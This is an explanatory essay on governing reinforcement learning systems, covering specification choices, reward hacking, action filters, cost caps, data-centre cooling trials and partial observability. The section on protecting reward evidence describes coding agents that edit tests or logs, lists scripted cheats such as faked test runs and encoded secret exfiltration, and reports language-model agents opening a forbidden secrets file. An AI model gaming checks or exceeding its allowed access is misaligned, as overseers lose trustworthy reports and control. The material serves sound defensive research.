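# Governing reinforcement learning systems through specification, simulation testing and policy auditing

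## What a reinforcement learning system is and where its value choices lie

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers have used the method to play games, cool data centres, recommend videos and fine-tune chatbots. Supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, only makes predictions, such as how long someone will watch a given video, while a reinforcement learning system chooses the video, records the viewer's response, and chooses again.

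Nobody writes down the behaviour of a reinforcement learning system in advance, so the people who build and oversee it steer it indirectly. They define the problem it learns to solve, test the trained system in simulated environments, and examine how it behaves. Alongside engineering decisions, they make value choices, meaning decisions about what is good, fair or acceptable, and these often look like engineering decisions too.

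### The loop of observation, action and reward

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) explains the loop with a hypothetical video app. A clip plays when someone opens the app. The viewer can swipe to skip it, and if she watches to the end, the next clip starts automatically. An engineer could write a rule by hand that finds the topic whose clips she most often watches to the end and shows her recent clips about it. That rule bores people who like variety, and it never shows viewers new topics they would enjoy.

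With reinforcement learning, the engineer specifies only the rule's general form, a function from viewing history to next clip, and a reward, most naturally total watch time. The system then shows clips, records the minutes watched and adjusts the rule to increase the reward. It must sometimes show clips it hasn't tried, because otherwise it learns nothing about them.

In each round of the loop, the app receives an observation, here the list of clips the viewer has watched or skipped and how much of each she saw. It then chooses an action from its action space, the set of clips it can play. It receives a reward, and the viewer's situation changes. The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy, which training is meant to improve.

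The state is everything that matters for what happens next, and the observation is the part of the state that the system receives. The observation can omit much of the state. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their recorded histories match, so a recommender has no basis for treating them differently, even though Alice is more likely than Bob to read an article on federal politics.

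The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. In the standard notation, set out in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the next state $s_{t+1}$ is drawn from $P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. Given these two, earlier states and actions add no information about the next state, and a problem with this property is called a Markov decision process. For the video app, the transition function covers the viewer's boredom, curiosity and fatigue, and when she puts her phone away. Nobody knows the full function, but the system can learn from experience which states tend to follow which clips.

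The choice of which clips to recommend can change how long people keep watching. *WatchLens* (2026) compared two rules for recommending the next video, on a test platform with 1,000 popular short videos in five categories. One rule listed videos from the category already playing, while the other spread its list evenly over all five. The same-category rule kept people longer on all four measures, and the largest relative change was in total watch time per session. Neither rule was produced by training, but a trained policy could learn to exploit the same effect.

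Because actions have delayed effects, the system cannot simply maximise the next reward. It maximises the expected value of the discounted return, a sum in which later rewards usually count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^H r_H = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the time horizon (the last step that counts), and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, while if it is 1, a minute of watching at the end of the horizon counts as much as a minute now.

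### How a technical setting carries a value choice

Suppose the app can show one of two clips. The first brings an immediate payoff of 10. The second brings nothing immediately but leads the viewer to something worth 12 ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later payoff is worth 12 × 0.99¹⁰, or 10.9, so the system chooses the second clip. With the same viewer and clips but a discount factor of 0.95, the later payoff is worth 12 × 0.95¹⁰, or 7.2, so the system chooses the first. The choice switches at a discount factor of about 0.982.

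*What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023), a study of programs that trace nerve fibres through brain scans, gives 0.9 to 0.99 as the standard range for the discount factor. The choice within that range makes a large difference. A reward of 1 per step, continued forever, has a discounted total of 100 at a factor of 0.99 and 20 at 0.95.

How the discount factor is chosen depends on the discipline. Economists, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), treat it as a person's actual willingness to trade present for future consumption. In reinforcement learning, a factor below 1 also keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and makes the learning updates converge on a single answer, so engineers often treat it as a setting to tune. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, holds that the factor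 should ideally come from the task. It adds that with neural networks, a lower factor tends to make performance much more stable, even when the objective includes no discounting.

An engineer who lowers a video app's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 to stabilize training also decides how much the viewer's next hour counts relative to the next minute, perhaps without intending to.

Far-sighted settings are not necessarily better for viewers. In a test on 40 million users of a video platform, *RecoMind* (2025) compared a learned policy with a greedy policy that looked only one step ahead. The learned policy raised the number of videos watched by 8.85%, "long watches" (ten seconds or more) by 15.81% and saved videos by 3.69%. *RecoMind* presents these gains as greater satisfaction. Saving a video is some evidence of that, but the firmest finding is that planning ahead within a session gets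 people to watch more.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation in which planning ahead leads a recommender to polarise users. The recommender shows a simulated user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earns reward for clicks. Based on social media research, the simulation assumes that seeing posts from the opposing side gradually strengthens a partisan's preference for posts from her own. With left-wing users, the learned policy spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their politics. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they seldom click, and afterwards collected more clicks on left-wing posts than it could have at the start. The policy exploited polarisation with every simulated user except the centrist.

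A strongly left-wing user initially clicks 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, so showing her eight right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones loses about 2.4 expected clicks. If those posts raise her left-wing click rate to the simulation's ceiling of 75%, each later left-wing post brings an extra 0.35 expected clicks, and seven of them make up the loss. A policy with a horizon of one step would never accept that initial loss. Kasirzadeh and Evans stress that their model of polarisation is greatly simplified. They built it to test whether a standard algorithm would find such a strategy where one existed, and the algorithm did.

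### What people write and what the system learns

The discount factor belongs to the specification, the designers' definition of the learning problem. The specification also fixes the actions, the observations and states, the reward, the time horizon and any constraints, which are limits the policy must respect whatever reward it gives up. People write all of this. The policy comes out of training. For the video app, a designer might settle the specification in either of these ways:

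| Part of the specification | A convenient choice | Another choice someone could defend |
|---|---|---|
| Action space | Any clip in the catalogue | Reviewed clips only, plus a screen that suggests a break |
| Observation | Clips watched and skipped | The same, plus the viewer's age |
| Reward | Minutes watched | The viewer's own rating a day later |
| Time horizon | One session | One month |
| Discount factor | 0.95 | 0.99 |
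| Constraint | None | At most three clips in a row on one topic |

Switching any choice from the middle column to the right-hand one could make the same learning algorithm produce a different policy. Evidence can show what each choice leads to, but not whether the app ought to aim for minutes or next-day ratings.

Designers also choose where the learning problem ends. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) describe researchers as drawing a "bounding box" around the system they study, and warn of the framing trap, in which the box leaves out part of what matters. The term comes from earlier work on fairness.

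The same vocabulary can describe a chatbot, as in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023). The state is the text of the conversation, and the observation is the part that fits in the model's context window. The actions are the tokens, or word fragments, that make up the chatbot's answer. A user's thumbs up or thumbs down can serve as reward, and the user's next message moves the conversation to a new state.

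### Three kinds of feedback

A specification describes the problem as it was when someone wrote it. Once a policy is running, information flows back and may change the problem. Gilbert and colleagues classify this feedback by the route it takes.

In control feedback, a system uses what it observes to choose its next action, while the rule for choosing stays fixed. A thermostat measures the temperature and switches the furnace on or off, and the video app detects that a user has skipped a clip and picks a different sort.

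Behavioural feedback changes the rule a system follows. A smart thermostat can use its record of past temperatures to adjust how quickly it fires the furnace, and the video app revises its policy based on minutes watched. The revised policy then determines which clips viewers see, and therefore what data the next revision uses. This makes responsibility hard to assign. Gilbert and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether the viewer or the company is responsible when someone starts watching violent extremist videos and the system learns to offer her more of them.

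Domain feedback, also called exogenous feedback or exo-feedback, runs through the people, markets and institutions outside the specification. Smart thermostats may change what people regard as a comfortable home, and in large enough numbers they change the electrical load of a whole town. Video makers notice what the app promotes, and some turn to outrage or conspiracy to get promoted. The designers' policy has then altered the supply of clips, which they had taken as given.

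A designer could try to include the video makers in the specification by adding them to the state and planning over months. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert and colleagues doubt that this can work in general, because the observations would have to be rich enough, and the horizon long enough, to capture all of the system's effects. They regard some domain feedback as unavoidable. A supervised model can also produce this feedback if engineers keep retraining it on fresh data.

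### Four design choices and their risks

Within the specification, Gilbert and colleagues single out four choices and attach a risk to each.

Scoping the horizon means deciding how far ahead the system plans. A self-driving car with too short a horizon may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign. One with too long a horizon may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or prepare for congestion miles ahead, enraging the drivers behind it. Planning further ahead also takes more information, which creates a risk of "inappropriate flow", where information passes between people in different roles in ways that break the norms of the field. For example, a video app that plans to keep creators posting as well as viewers watching has to combine its data on both.

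Defining the reward brings the risk of reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In an example from Gilbert and colleagues, designers want a program to find its way through a maze. They reward it for being close to the goal, and it learns to go around the maze instead.

The reward in that example is $-\lVert x_t - x_d \rVert^2$, the negative of the squared distance between the program's position $x_t$ and the destination $x_d$. It is highest at the destination and has no term for the route. The video app uses minutes watched as a proxy for enjoyment, but a viewer may also watch for a long time because she cannot stop.

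Pruning information means leaving things out of the states or actions so that the system learns faster or more reliably. A car that simply keeps a set distance from other road users is far easier to train than one that monitors pedestrians' eyes for signs that they are about to cross. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* that a car with sensors only for the road surface shifts a burden from its designers to pedestrians. They call this risk regulatory capture, a term that fits loosely here because it usually means that an agency has come to serve the industry it oversees. The worry is that once such cars dominate the streets, only what their sensors register will count, and public authorities will have an incentive to redesign the streets to suit the cars.

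In multi-agent training, several learning systems act in one environment. Gilbert and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the idea that control over a metric may backfire once others respond to it strategically. Learning systems can respond to each other before any regulator can intervene. The white paper cites as an early warning the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly produced a trillion-dollar market loss.

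Matching each choice to one risk oversimplifies the evidence. In the tractography study, programs could collect extra reward by looping around in the brain's white matter instead of finishing their path in the grey matter. This is reward hacking, but the study suggests changing the horizon, because a lower discount factor might make the immediate loss from a loop outweigh the later gain. The polarising recommender also needed both a reward for clicks and a horizon long enough to benefit from them. The four choices are therefore more useful as questions to ask about any specification than as an account of which fault causes which harm.

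### Why risk enters with the specification

Gilbert and colleagues locate the main risks of ordinary machine learning in a model's outputs, such as whether its decisions are fair, and those of reinforcement learning in the initial specification. They conclude that scrutiny of reinforcement learning has to start before training. Training pushes the policy toward whatever earns the most reward under the specification. If the designers left something out, a better learning algorithm will not correct the omission and may well exploit it. The resulting policy can be optimal under the specification but wrong for the setting in which it operates.

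Output checks can miss harm here because a reviewer might not reject any single clip in an evening of compulsive watching. The harm lies in the sequence, which results from the reward and the horizon. By the time the harm shows up in usage figures, viewers and video makers may already have changed their habits.

The contrast with ordinary machine learning is somewhat overdrawn, because whoever picks the label for a supervised model also writes a specification. A good specification does not guarantee a good policy. The Reward Reports paper itself notes that small changes in implementation can shift behaviour substantially, so outputs need checking as well as specifications.

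### The three levers

Designers control the system through its specification, ideally together with people who know the domain and people with the authority to make the value choices involved. They write the specification before training and revise it whenever experience gives them reason to. Gilbert and colleagues want designers to record these choices in a running document called a Reward Report.

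Engineers do most simulation testing. They run the policy in a simulator, a computer model of the real environment, before release and after significant retraining. They can test how a simulated car responds to a thousand simulated pedestrians without hurting anyone, but the results are less reliable when the simulation gap, the difference between performance in the simulator and in the world, is large. For systems with several learning agents in critical industries, Gilbert and colleagues want designers to state the number, type and range of the simulated environments, so that regulators can also validate the behaviour before deployment.

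Policy auditing is a structured comparison of a trained policy's behavior with a stated claim or standard. A company's own reviewers, outside auditors or a public agency can carry it out. In 2022 Gilbert and colleagues wrote that mechanisms for auditing reinforcement learning systems before and after deployment were missing. An audit before launch can catch a policy that already hacks its reward. Audits are also needed after launch to detect domain feedback, because people start making clips to suit the video app only once it is running.

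## Deciding what the system may do

The action space comes early in a specification because a policy can only choose actions in that space. If a video app's designers leave out the option of suggesting a break, training can't produce a policy that suggests one. Designers decide which actions exist, how finely to divide them, how often the system acts, and which actions are off limits in which states.

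### Choosing the actions

Adding actions can improve the best possible policy and never makes it worse, but it gives the learning algorithm more to try before it finds that policy. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) studies this trade-off in video games. In the Obstacle Tower Challenge, a contest for game-playing programs, the winners kept 12 of the 54 available combinations of controls and the runners-up kept 6. Entrants in a Minecraft contest often removed the "backward" button because an untrained program would otherwise jitter between forward and backward instead of exploring.

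In a simple game of steering to a goal, programs learned more slowly when they could also move backward or sideways. On Atari games, removing the buttons that a game doesn't need made no clear difference on average. In *Enduro*, programs did better with the full set of buttons than with the reduced one, although the extra buttons added no new moves. Designers should therefore test the effect of removing an action that looks useless.

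Safety is a separate reason to leave an action out. A car can smooth highway traffic by adjusting only its speed, so its policy doesn't need to control the steering.

Designers also choose how to express an action. A robot arm's policy can specify how fast each joint should turn or how far the hand should move. Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, trained policies in a simulator with four such formats and then ran them on a real arm that had to pick up or push a block. Joint velocities gave the smoothest movement and the best final performance. The team also rescaled the commands between simulator and robot, so a full-strength joint-velocity command had a scale of 1.0 in the simulator but only 0.20 on the real arm for picking and 0.15 for pushing. A reviewer who knows only the names of the actions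 would miss this setting, which determines how fast the arm moves.

In *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared ways to command robots that learned by imitating demonstrations, without a reward. Over more than 13,000 real trials, commands to move by some amount consistently worked better than commands to move to a fixed position. Joint commands did better than hand commands with plenty of data and training, but hand commands did better when the team transferred a policy to a different robot.

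### How finely to divide them, and how often to act

The number of possible actions grows quickly as designers allow more values for each setting. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials in which a learned policy ran the chillers, cooling towers and pumps at two commercial sites. At one site the policy controlled 12 settings. Five were counts, such as the number of pumps running, and seven were continuous quantities, such as water temperatures. The counts alone allow 432 combinations. With four values for each continuous setting, the total is 432 × 4⁷, or about 7 million. With ten values, it is more than 4 billion. The policy had to choose an action within a minute.

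Dividing a range of settings into a few coarse options makes it quicker to search and easier to review, but can leave out the best setting. Designers of a sepsis treatment policy accept this trade-off when they sort drug doses into a grid. Luo and colleagues compromised by sampling many values close to the current setting and a few farther away.

Acting more often gives a policy more chances to correct itself but increases the amount of data the algorithm needs, as *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning strategies of Flow Control through a multi-environment approach* (2019) gives an example from a simulated fluid in which vortices form at regular intervals. When the policy acted 200 times per vortex cycle, its random trial actions changed too quickly to affect the flow, and it learned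 nothing. One action per cycle was too few to control the vortices, and about ten worked best.

The interval between actions also changes the effect of the discount factor, because the factor applies once per step. At a factor of 0.99, a reward one hour away keeps 89% of its value if the system acts every five minutes, but only 55% if it acts every minute. An engineer who makes a controller act more often without raising the factor therefore reduces the weight given to later rewards.

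Slow equipment may need separate treatment. The cooling policy acted every five minutes, but a chiller could switch on and off at most once every two hours. Luo and colleagues therefore used a hand-written rule to set the number of chillers running. They also didn't let the policy control the order in which chillers start, because that order could change only every few weeks.

### Forbidding actions in particular states

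A car can safely change lanes on an empty road but not when another car is alongside. Designers can leave such an action out, block it with an action filter whenever it is dangerous, or permit it and limit the harm it causes on average.

Leaving an action out is the easiest limit to check, because a reviewer only has to read the list of allowed actions. But the system then can't take that action even when it would help, such as when a car needs to change lanes to go around a stalled truck.

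An action filter, or shield, decides state by state. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) defines it as a function $S(s,a)$ that equals 1 if action $a$ is safe in state $s$ and 0 if it is not. The filtered policy drops the unsafe actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

$$\pi^S(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,S(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,S(s,a')}$$

Suppose a car's policy would accelerate with probability 0.5, hold its speed with probability 0.3 and brake with probability 0.2. If the filter forbids accelerating, the car holds its speed with probability 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.4. If no action is safe, a default policy takes over.

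Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. A filter can also change an unsafe action after the policy has chosen it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) distinguishes replacement, which substitutes some safe action, from projection, which substitutes the closest safe one. If the policy chooses 80 km/h where the safe maximum is 60, projection sets the speed to 60, while replacement might switch to a backup controller that stops the car.

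To build a filter, engineers need a model of where each action leads. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulated world where a program must cross slippery ground without falling into lava. The software generates the model, computes the risk of every action in every state, and blocks actions according to a risk threshold.

Someone has to pick that threshold. Limiting the risk of each action also does not cap the total risk. If each of 100 successive actions carries an independent 0.9% risk of disaster, all of them pass a 1% threshold, yet the chance of at least one disaster is about 60%. Errors in the model can also let a dangerous action through or block the best safe one.

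Filters also affect what the policy learns. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the algorithm on the executed action, not only on the unsafe action the policy proposed. Otherwise a policy that keeps proposing 80 km/h is rewarded for driving at 60, and the car may speed if someone later removes the filter. Reviewers therefore need a log of both proposed and executed actions.

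### Capping expected harm

For some harms, no single action is clearly the one to forbid. A delivery robot moving through a crowd always has some chance of bumping into someone. Designers can leave its actions available and cap the expected harm instead. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step produces a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward $r_t$, and the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

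Here $d$ is the cap. Writing $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected total reward and $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected total cost, the problem's Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ (lambda) sets the penalty for each unit of expected cost. A common training method alternates between improving the policy under the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$, raising it when the policy's expected cost exceeds the cap and lowering it when the expected cost is below the cap.

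Suppose a company can run its delivery robots under a fast policy or a slow one. In each district, the fast policy earns 100 a month with 4 expected incidents, and the slow policy earns 90 with 1. If the company subtracts a penalty of $\lambda$ per incident, the fast policy is worth $100 - 4\lambda$ and the slow one $90 - \lambda$. The two are equal at $\lambda = 10/3$, or about 3.33. The fast policy is worth more at lower penalties, and the slow policy is worth more at higher ones.

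Suppose the company instead sets a cap of 2 expected incidents. Using the fast policy for a fraction $p$ of the time gives $4p + (1 - p) = 1 + 3p$ incidents, which reaches 2 when $p$ is one third. This mixture earns 93.3. Raising the cap by one incident would let the company use the fast policy for another third of the time and earn another 3.33, so the cap implies the same trade-off between reward and incidents. If a unit of reward stands for $1,000, the company gives up about $3,330 to avoid each incident, whether or not anyone has calculated that figure.

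Someone has to choose either the cap or the price, and how much money an avoided incident is worth is a value choice.

Caps and penalties can also lead to different deployed systems. At a penalty of exactly 3.33, every mixture of the two policies scores the same, so no fixed penalty singles out the mixture that uses the fast policy a third of the time. An algorithm that adjusts the penalty will swing between the two policies. If it changes the penalty by 0.1 for each incident above or below the cap, a round with the fast policy raises the penalty by 0.2 and a round with the slow policy lowers it by 0.1. Over many rounds, it uses the fast policy a third of the time and meets the cap on average. But an engineer who deploys only the policy from the final round will get either 4 incidents a month or 1, not the average of 2.

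A cap on the average also doesn't determine who bears the risk. The company could run the fast policy everywhere for one month in three, or permanently in a third of its districts. Both plans average 2 incidents, but under the second, some districts would have four times as many as the others.

### Google's data-centre cooling and later trials

Google's system for cooling its data centres at first made recommendations, which human operators vetted and carried out. It still worked this way when Google (2016) announced that DeepMind's machine learning had reduced cooling energy by 40%. The operators found vetting and carrying out the recommendations too much work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly.

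Every five minutes, the cloud software takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of cooling actions would affect future energy use. There are billions of possible actions, and the software discards any in which it has low confidence. It checks the best remaining ones against the operators' list of safety limits. The data centre's control system then checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out, so it can catch mistakes made by the cloud software. Operators can take back control at any time, and the site then returns to its ordinary rules.

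Google also narrowed the operating range, trading some savings for reliability. Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% lower than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% lower nine months later. Since the comparison is with past performance, other changes at the sites could account for part of the gain.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may use predictive control, in which software forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. But Luo and colleagues, who include DeepMind and Google staff, describe their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The safety limits would work the same way in either case.

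In their own trials, Luo and colleagues' policy had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. The program could guarantee the action limits by discarding any candidate that broke one. For the sensor limits it relied on ten neural networks that predicted the readings, and it allowed an action only if

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ measures how much the networks disagree, $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$, set to 1, determines the safety margin. With a limit of 45°F and an average prediction of 44.3°F, an action passes if $\sigma$ is 0.5 but not if it is 1.

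Luo and colleagues considered penalties for breaking the sensor limits, but found it "very hard to elicit" specific values. Building managers could recognise a violation, but they had never had to write all their limits down in mathematical form. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left no permitted action, so the building's ordinary controller took over. At other times that controller took useful actions that the policy's limits ruled out. The team worked with Trane, the building-management company in the trials, to relax limits that proved too strict.

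In contrast, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts temperature limits into the reward as weighted penalties. For a temperature $T$ and a limit $\rho$, the penalty before weighting is $\ln(1 + e^{T - \rho})$. It is 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 3.05 at three degrees above. This encourages the policy to stay well below the limit but does not prevent it from exceeding the limit. The weights determine how much extra energy use is acceptable to keep the room cooler.

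The operator of the data centre, a commercial site in China, first let the policy control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, and finally all 11. This let the operator see results before giving the policy more control. Efficiency improved by 14–18% with 4 units, 16% with 6 and 20–21% with all 11. These tests took place in different months, so the number of units may not explain the whole difference. Zhan and colleagues recorded no temperature violations in more than 2,000 hours of operation.

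Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes the smallest action space among these cases. The policy in that pilot adjusted only the target airflow to the servers.

| Trial | What the policy controlled | Basis of comparison | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao | Cooling in several data centres | Historical performance | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling |
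| Luo and colleagues | Chillers, cooling towers and pumps | A tuned rule-based controller, on alternate days | 9% and 13% less energy at the two sites |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fan speeds and water valves | Standard controllers under similar server loads | 14–21% less cooling energy relative to server energy |
| Meta | Supply airflow target | The existing control system | 20% less fan energy and 4% less water |

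According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), such savings are not always directly comparable and may be of little help in predicting what operators would save at their own sites. Luo and colleagues' trials provide the most convincing comparison here because they alternated the controllers by day, so both faced similar weather and demand.

Those trials also showed the difference between limiting a quantity and limiting a measurement of it. One rule kept the water supply at or below 45°F, as measured by a sensor in a shared pipe. The chillers' own sensors read 2°F higher, so the policy learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which the pipe sensor registered as 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as a useful correction for miscalibration, but if the chillers' sensors were right, the water was warmer than the rule allowed.

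### Protecting the evidence behind the reward

The cooling policy could not alter the pipe sensor's records, but a language-model agent works by running commands on a computer and may be able to alter the records that determine its reward. Suppose a coding agent receives a reward of 1 if its program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. If honest work succeeds 60% of the time and editing the tests succeeds every time, training will favour editing the tests. A penalty for cheating will not help if the agent can also alter the log that would reveal it. Designers therefore have to exclude edits to the tests and the log from the agent's action space.

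*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026), released in November 2026, presents a method in which an agent can act only through channels that record what it does. A separate program, which the agent cannot reach, adds a cryptographic signature to each record so that any later edit can be detected. After the task ends, a verifier without network access computes the reward from the signed record and the final state of the files and services. If the task requires a report from the agent, the verifier checks the report's required statements against this evidence.

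A coding agent still has to edit some of the files the verifier reads, so the verifier compares the test files with the originals and reruns the tests on the finished code in isolation.

Before a task is released, the verifier must score honest solutions 1 and scripted cheats 0. Ghosh wrote 4 honest solutions and 40 cheats, including faked test runs, an attempt to shut down the file sensor, and secrets sent out in encoded form. Most of the cheats complete the task honestly except for one violation, so a score of 0 shows that the verifier caught it.

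All 44 scripts received the required scores, but only after repairs. In an earlier version, a cheat that wrote a secret key backwards into a file scored 1, and an agent could add a fake copy of the testing program that printed a passing result. Ghosh fixed both flaws and added scripted cheats to check for them.

Ghosh then asked three of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5, to replace a leaked key. Their instructions were not to open a file containing other services' secrets. They could still open it, but the system would record this and withhold the reward.

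The agents opened the forbidden file in 11 of 24 attempts: Haiku in 7 of 8, Sonnet in 3 of 8 and Opus in 1 of 8. Typically, an agent searched the whole project for leftover copies of the old key, and the search opened the forbidden file too. Someone who checked only the final result would have missed this.

When Ghosh added a paragraph at that step repeating the rule and explaining that searches counted, none of 24 attempts broke the rule. The number of fully successful attempts rose from 11 to 23. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the paragraph's position from that of its wording, and eight attempts per model are too few to estimate rates precisely.

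In 127 other attempts by Opus on eight tasks, Ghosh found no shortcut that earned a reward. But none of the models had trained against these graders, and training would test the graders much harder.

### Harm through permitted actions

An action limit makes an act impossible as long as it covers every way of doing it. A filter that blocked only commands naming the forbidden file would have failed in Ghosh's experiment, because a search of the whole project can read the file without naming it. Making the file unreadable to the agent would have worked.

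Even with a complete limit on actions, a policy can still do harm with the actions that remain. The recommender that polarised simulated users used ordinary political posts, each of which a filter could reasonably have allowed. To prevent that harm, designers would have to limit sequences of posts or change the reward.

Limits also take options away from particular people. If a video app may show only reviewed clips, viewers are safer, but new creators have to wait for an audience. Slowing delivery robots reduces the risk to pedestrians but makes customers wait longer. Gilbert and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a way to choose how a service works, whom it serves and under what conditions. The studies of action spaces described above measure learning speed, smoothness and task success, but not who loses an option or whether they would accept the loss. In Luo and colleagues'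 trials, building managers set the limits meant to keep occupants comfortable, so they also decided how much discomfort occupants should tolerate to save energy.

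## Deciding what the system can observe

The observation determines which situations a policy can tell apart. If a car's sensors give the same readings in two situations, its policy has to treat both situations the same way, even if a child is standing behind a parked van in one of them. Engineers call this partial observability. Designers can reduce the problem by adding inputs or by letting the system remember more, but both make the policy harder to train.

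### Inputs, memory and summaries

A single camera image shows where a cyclist is but not how fast she is moving. If the system also keeps the image from a tenth of a second earlier, it can work out her speed without another sensor. If she has moved half a metre between the two images, she is riding at 5 metres per second, or 18 km/h.

Keeping the whole past is seldom practical. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, each of the 30 political posts has six possible results (three sources, clicked or ignored), so there are 6³⁰, or about 2 × 10²³, possible histories. The recommender therefore keeps only six counts, which are the numbers of posts shown and clicked from each source. After 30 posts, only 324,632 combinations of these counts are possible, so the learning algorithm can encounter the same combination often enough to learn from it.

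The counts don't record the order of events. A user who clicked on her first five left-wing posts and ignored the next five has the same counts as a user who did the reverse, although the first may be losing interest and the second gaining it. Some recommenders count clicks separately for the last hour, the last six hours and the last day, which preserves some of the timing.

A summary is good enough if the rest of the history would not improve predictions of what happens next. Engineers can check this by training one predictor on the summary and another on the summary plus the information they dropped. If the second predicts better, the summary has left out useful information, though this only matters if it would change the best action. This can happen in medicine, as the sepsis treatment models discussed later show.

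### A pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose a car approaches a person standing at the kerb. Waiting carries a penalty of 1 for the delay. Driving on carries no penalty if the person stays put and a penalty of 50 if the person steps out. If the chance of stepping out is $p$, the expected penalty for driving on is $50p$, so driving on is better when $p$ is below 2%. At a 1% chance the expected penalty is 0.5 and the car should drive on, while at a 5% chance it is 2.5 and the car should wait.

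Now suppose the car passes ten such sites equally often. At nine of them the chance is 1%, and at the tenth, beside a school, it is 5%. If the observation doesn't distinguish the school from the other sites, the policy can only respond to the average:

$$\frac{9 \times 1\% + 1 \times 5\%}{10} = 1.4\%$$

Driving on then has an expected cost of 0.7, which is less than 1, so the car drives on everywhere. Over 1,000 passes at each site, people step out in front of the moving car about 140 times, 50 of them at the school. A car that recognised the school would wait there and avoid all 50, which would lower the expected cost of one pass at each site from 7 to 5.5. When the car can't recognise the school, the people there bear all of the extra cost.

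The expected cost per pass doesn't show that the policy can't tell the school from the other sites. Driving on everywhere has an expected cost of 0.7, compared with 1 for waiting everywhere, so an engineer who looks only at these averages concludes that the policy is working. An action filter that relies on the same observation won't help, because it can't tell the sites apart either.

An imperfect sensor may help. Suppose a detector for school signs flags 80% of passes at the school and wrongly flags 10% of passes elsewhere. After a flag, the chance that someone steps out is about 2.9%, so the car waits. Without a flag it is about 1.1%, so the car drives on. The expected cost per pass falls from 0.7 to 0.625, half the improvement perfect recognition would bring. But if the detector wrongly flags 50% of passes elsewhere, the chance after a flag is only 1.6%. The car then drives on with or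 without a flag, so the sensor makes no difference.

Designers who can't add a sensor can instead raise the penalty they assign to a person stepping out. If the penalty is above about 71, the car waits at all ten sites. This protects people at the school but delays passengers at the other nine sites. The designers have to choose between these groups because the car observes too little, and a better sensor would let it serve both.

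### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Waymo's self-driving cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, while Tesla's driver-assistance software relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, according to the trade publication Just Auto. Gilbert and colleagues report Tesla's argument that cameras see at least as well as human eyes, and that using a single type of sensor makes the engineering simpler and more reliable and removes delays between different sensors. They object that Tesla did not document how much the change saved or how it affected the cars' behaviour, such as the distance they keep from the vehicle in front.

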